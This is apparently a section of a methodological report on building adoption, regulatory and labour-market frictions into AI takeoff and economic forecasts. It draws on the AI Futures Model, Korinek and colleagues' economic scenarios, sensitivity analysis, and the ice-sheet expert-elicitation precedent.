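The AI Futures Model projects how AI automates AI research. Its inputs include the leading developer's compute and staff over time, so the compute input can reflect limits on chips or power. The project has also used the model to study mandatory delays. The model treats general abilities only roughly and leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, so delays in hospitals or call centres have to be added to its dates afterwards.

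The project's earlier AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, included an "all things considered" estimate that adjusted subjectively for geopolitics and the economy. A critic objected that the project had given no further information about this adjustment, so readers could not tell how much delay it contained or why.

The model released in December 2025 was more open about this. Lifland moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. But he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model omits the automation of chip production. He published a list of the adjustments he considered. They are still one person's judgement, but readers can dispute them one at a time, and a panel's estimates could replace some of them.

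Later versions combine data and judgement. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated time it takes for the length of coding tasks that AI can handle to double. New measurements led Kokotajlo to lower the median from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also estimated that AI could take over all coding once it could handle tasks that take humans one year, rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That second change rests much more on judgement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate how much compute full coding automation requires, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI revenue.

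New evidence soon departed from this version's forecasts as well. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive set of assumptions had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that can take over all AI research. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

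Filtering runs in this way can change the experts' distribution for a friction without anyone noticing. Suppose a panel thinks that severe and mild shortages of research compute are equally likely, and the modeller assigns each to half the runs. If 8% of the runs with mild shortages match the observed speed-up but only 2% of those with severe shortages do, then 80% of the surviving runs have mild shortages. This is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the model is right. But the model may be wrong about something else, and filtering will then shift the friction's distribution to compensate for that error. The modeller should publish the experts' distribution before and after filtering, and ask the experts about any large change.

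### Anthropic's economic scenarios

A model that Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026 has a more direct place for adoption. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, project the US economy to 2030 from a few quantities. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity by

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, *d* is how much of the work on those tasks people actually do with AI, and *a* is the gain each time, in logarithms. In their middle scenario for 2030, the values are 30%, 40% and 0.45, which gives a gain of about 3%. In the extreme one they are 50%, 60% and 0.80, which gives about 14%. If adoption in the extreme scenario reached only the 20% of their modest scenario, the gain would fall to about 5%.

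Korinek and colleagues start *d* at 10% in mid-2026 and let it follow an S-shaped curve that ends at 100%. A forecast for 2030 therefore fixes the whole curve:

| Adoption at the start of 2030 | Year in which it reaches half |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2036 |
| 40% | Late 2030 |
| 60% | Mid-2029 |

A panel's answer about adoption can be used directly in this calculation, but *d* is an average over old and new tasks. Suppose people use AI for 40% of the work on tasks it learned long ago, and for none of the work on an equally large group of tasks it has just learned. Then *d* is 20%. A modeller who used 40% for both groups would leave out the adoption delay for the newly learned tasks.

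The model also has frictions for workers, including a parameter for how well unemployed office and professional workers can compete for jobs in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculated a normal value of 0.17 from US employment data. AI has not yet displaced a significant share of these workers, so they could not measure the value for AI displacement and assumed 0.08 and 0.04 for the two faster scenarios.

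They also surveyed 10,980 US adults and turned the answers into parameters. Respondents learned that a normal job search takes about three months, then estimated how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months, so the parameter became

0.17 × 3 / 8 = 0.064

The survey shows how to estimate an abstract parameter from a question that people can understand. Converting the answers into the parameter assumes that search time depends only on that parameter, but in the model it also depends on the numbers of open jobs and job seekers. Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the median answer to each question. This hides much disagreement, since about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, and 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. A friction study should instead run the model on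 each expert's complete set of answers.

In this model, slow adoption cannot hold back AI's abilities because the scenarios fix those abilities in advance. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics. It is better suited to questions about AI's economic effect before 2030 than to questions about the feedback loop.

### Delays that shrink or grow as AI improves

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios with faster AI progress, one friction is higher and another is lower. Displaced workers find it harder to change occupation, partly because many others are looking at the same time. But employers outside office work advertise more quickly, filling 50% of their staff shortage each month in the extreme scenario, compared with 10% in the modest one. Both frictions are assumptions and stay constant throughout a scenario. GATE also keeps its adjustment-cost parameter constant during a run.

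A takeoff model can do better if experts have estimated delays for several levels of AI ability. In the earlier customer support example, an expert's median delays were nine years for AI that can do only this job, five for AI that can do almost any remote job, and three for AI that outperforms the best experts. Each estimate assumed that AI would stay at the same level, but AI improves during a takeoff, so the model needs a rule for combining the three.

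One simple rule treats adoption as a project. Firms complete one-ninth of it each year at the lowest level of AI capability, one-fifth at the next and one-third at the highest. Suppose AI reaches these levels in 2028, 2030 and 2032.

| Period | Progress per year | Completed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | 1/9 | 22% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 1/5 | 62% |
| From 2032 | 1/3 | 100% after another 1.1 years |

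AI does half the work after 5.1 years, in early 2033. If AI moved through each of the first two levels in six months, the delay would be 3.5 years. The delay depends on the speed of the takeoff, even though the expert's answers are the same in both cases. A modeller who drew one fixed delay at the start of each run would miss this.

The rule assumes that work done at one level still counts at the next. This seems reasonable for training staff and moving records, but less so for regulation. If alarming new abilities lead the FDA to demand a different kind of trial, a company may have to start again. The analyst can ask experts for the probability of a restart at each level and set progress back to zero in that share of the runs.

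Some parts of a delay may not shrink at all. Suppose two of the nine years come from contracts that nobody can end early, and AI can speed up the other seven years of planning and retraining. The delay is then

2 + 7 / *s*

where *s* is how many times faster the other work goes. At ten times the speed, the delay is 2.7 years. Even with unlimited speed it stays at two. Asking experts which steps have a minimum length, and why, keeps the model from reducing a delay to nearly nothing just because AI has become very capable.

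Each run of the model should also use the same expert at every level, and the same position in that expert's range for each level. If each level is drawn separately, long and short delays partly cancel out, and the total looks more certain than any expert thinks it is.

### Finding the friction that matters most

Once the frictions are in the model, the analyst can find which one accounts for most of the spread in the results. The first example, with model dates of 2030 and 2034, is small enough to work out by hand. Regulation took either 1 or 5 years, buildout took either 2 or 6, and the two ran in parallel. The final date had a variance of 6.69.

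When buildout takes 2 years, the average date is 2035.5, and when it takes 6 years, it is 2038. Those two averages have a variance of 1.56, which is 23% of the total. The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

| Input | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| The model's date for the ability | 60% |
| Buildout | 23% |
| Regulation | 8% |
| Regulation and buildout in combination | 8% |

Statisticians call the first three figures first-order Sobol indices. To estimate one from a large simulation, the analyst can sort the runs by that input, divide them into perhaps 20 groups, and compare the variance of the group averages with the total variance. This works only if the inputs are independent. If a public backlash lengthens both delays, the backlash should be a separate input.

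The last row of the table arises because regulation makes a difference only when buildout is quick. If buildout takes 6 years, the result is the same whether approval takes 1 year or 5. If buildout takes 2 years, approval in 5 years rather than 1 adds 3 years. An analyst who started from a slow buildout and changed one input at a time would conclude that regulation has no effect.

The ranking also depends on what the reader wants to know. The chance of an effect by 2035 is 25% with either regulatory delay, but 50% with a quick buildout and zero with a slow one. In this example, a better estimate of the regulatory delay would not help a government that needs to be ready by 2035, and a second panel on buildout would be much more useful.

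Sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that the modeller has allowed to vary. In the original AI 2027 timelines model, one of the two main growth curves assumed that each doubling of the length of tasks AI could complete took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

At 5%, it would be 90 months. But the original model used 10% in every run with that curve, so its range of results did not reflect uncertainty about one of its most influential assumptions. Lifland changed this after the criticism.

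The choice of takeoff model can affect a forecast more than any friction in the model. When the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the new model treated the automation of research differently. Running the same elicited delays through two takeoff models is a good test of whether a conclusion about frictions depends on one modeller's design.

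### Delays already in the data

A trend measured in the real world already includes the effects of the frictions present at the time. If waits for grid connections averaged 24 months while a compute trend was forming, and experts expect 36 months in future, the modeller should add only the effect of the extra 12 months.

Adding delays to Anthropic's scenarios requires similar care. Korinek and colleagues base their starting value for *m*, the share of tasks that AI affects, on how people use Claude, and they count tasks with little use as zero. Their starting value for *d* draws on surveys of firms that use AI. Slow adoption has therefore already lowered both values, and adding a delay for the years before mid-2026 would count it twice.

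### The ice-sheet precedent

Climate researchers have already put elicited numbers into projections that governments use. Computer models represent some of the processes that could make ice sheets collapse poorly, so Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, turned to the 2018 panel whose weights Cooke and colleagues later tested. The experts estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level under two stated amounts of warming:

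| Warming by 2100 | Median contribution | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues then added projections from other sources for the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers. In the 5°C case, the 95% quantile of total sea-level rise exceeded two metres. They also accounted for links between the ice-sheet processes; these links mainly affect the total's spread and upper end.

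The steps carry over well to a friction study. The experts estimated how ice would respond at two fixed levels of warming, so they did not also have to predict emissions. Fixing AI's ability in a friction study serves the same purpose. The experts' estimates replaced only the component of the calculation that models handled worst.

Ice-sheet experts had decades of measurements of the ice sheets they were judging, but nobody has measured how quickly firms adopt AI that outperforms the best human experts. Even with the ice-sheet measurements, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left the experts' estimates out of its main sea-level projections in 2021. It used them in a separate set labelled "low confidence", so that planners could see how high the water might rise if less understood processes took effect. A takeoff modeller can similarly publish one set of dates with the elicited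 frictions and one without.
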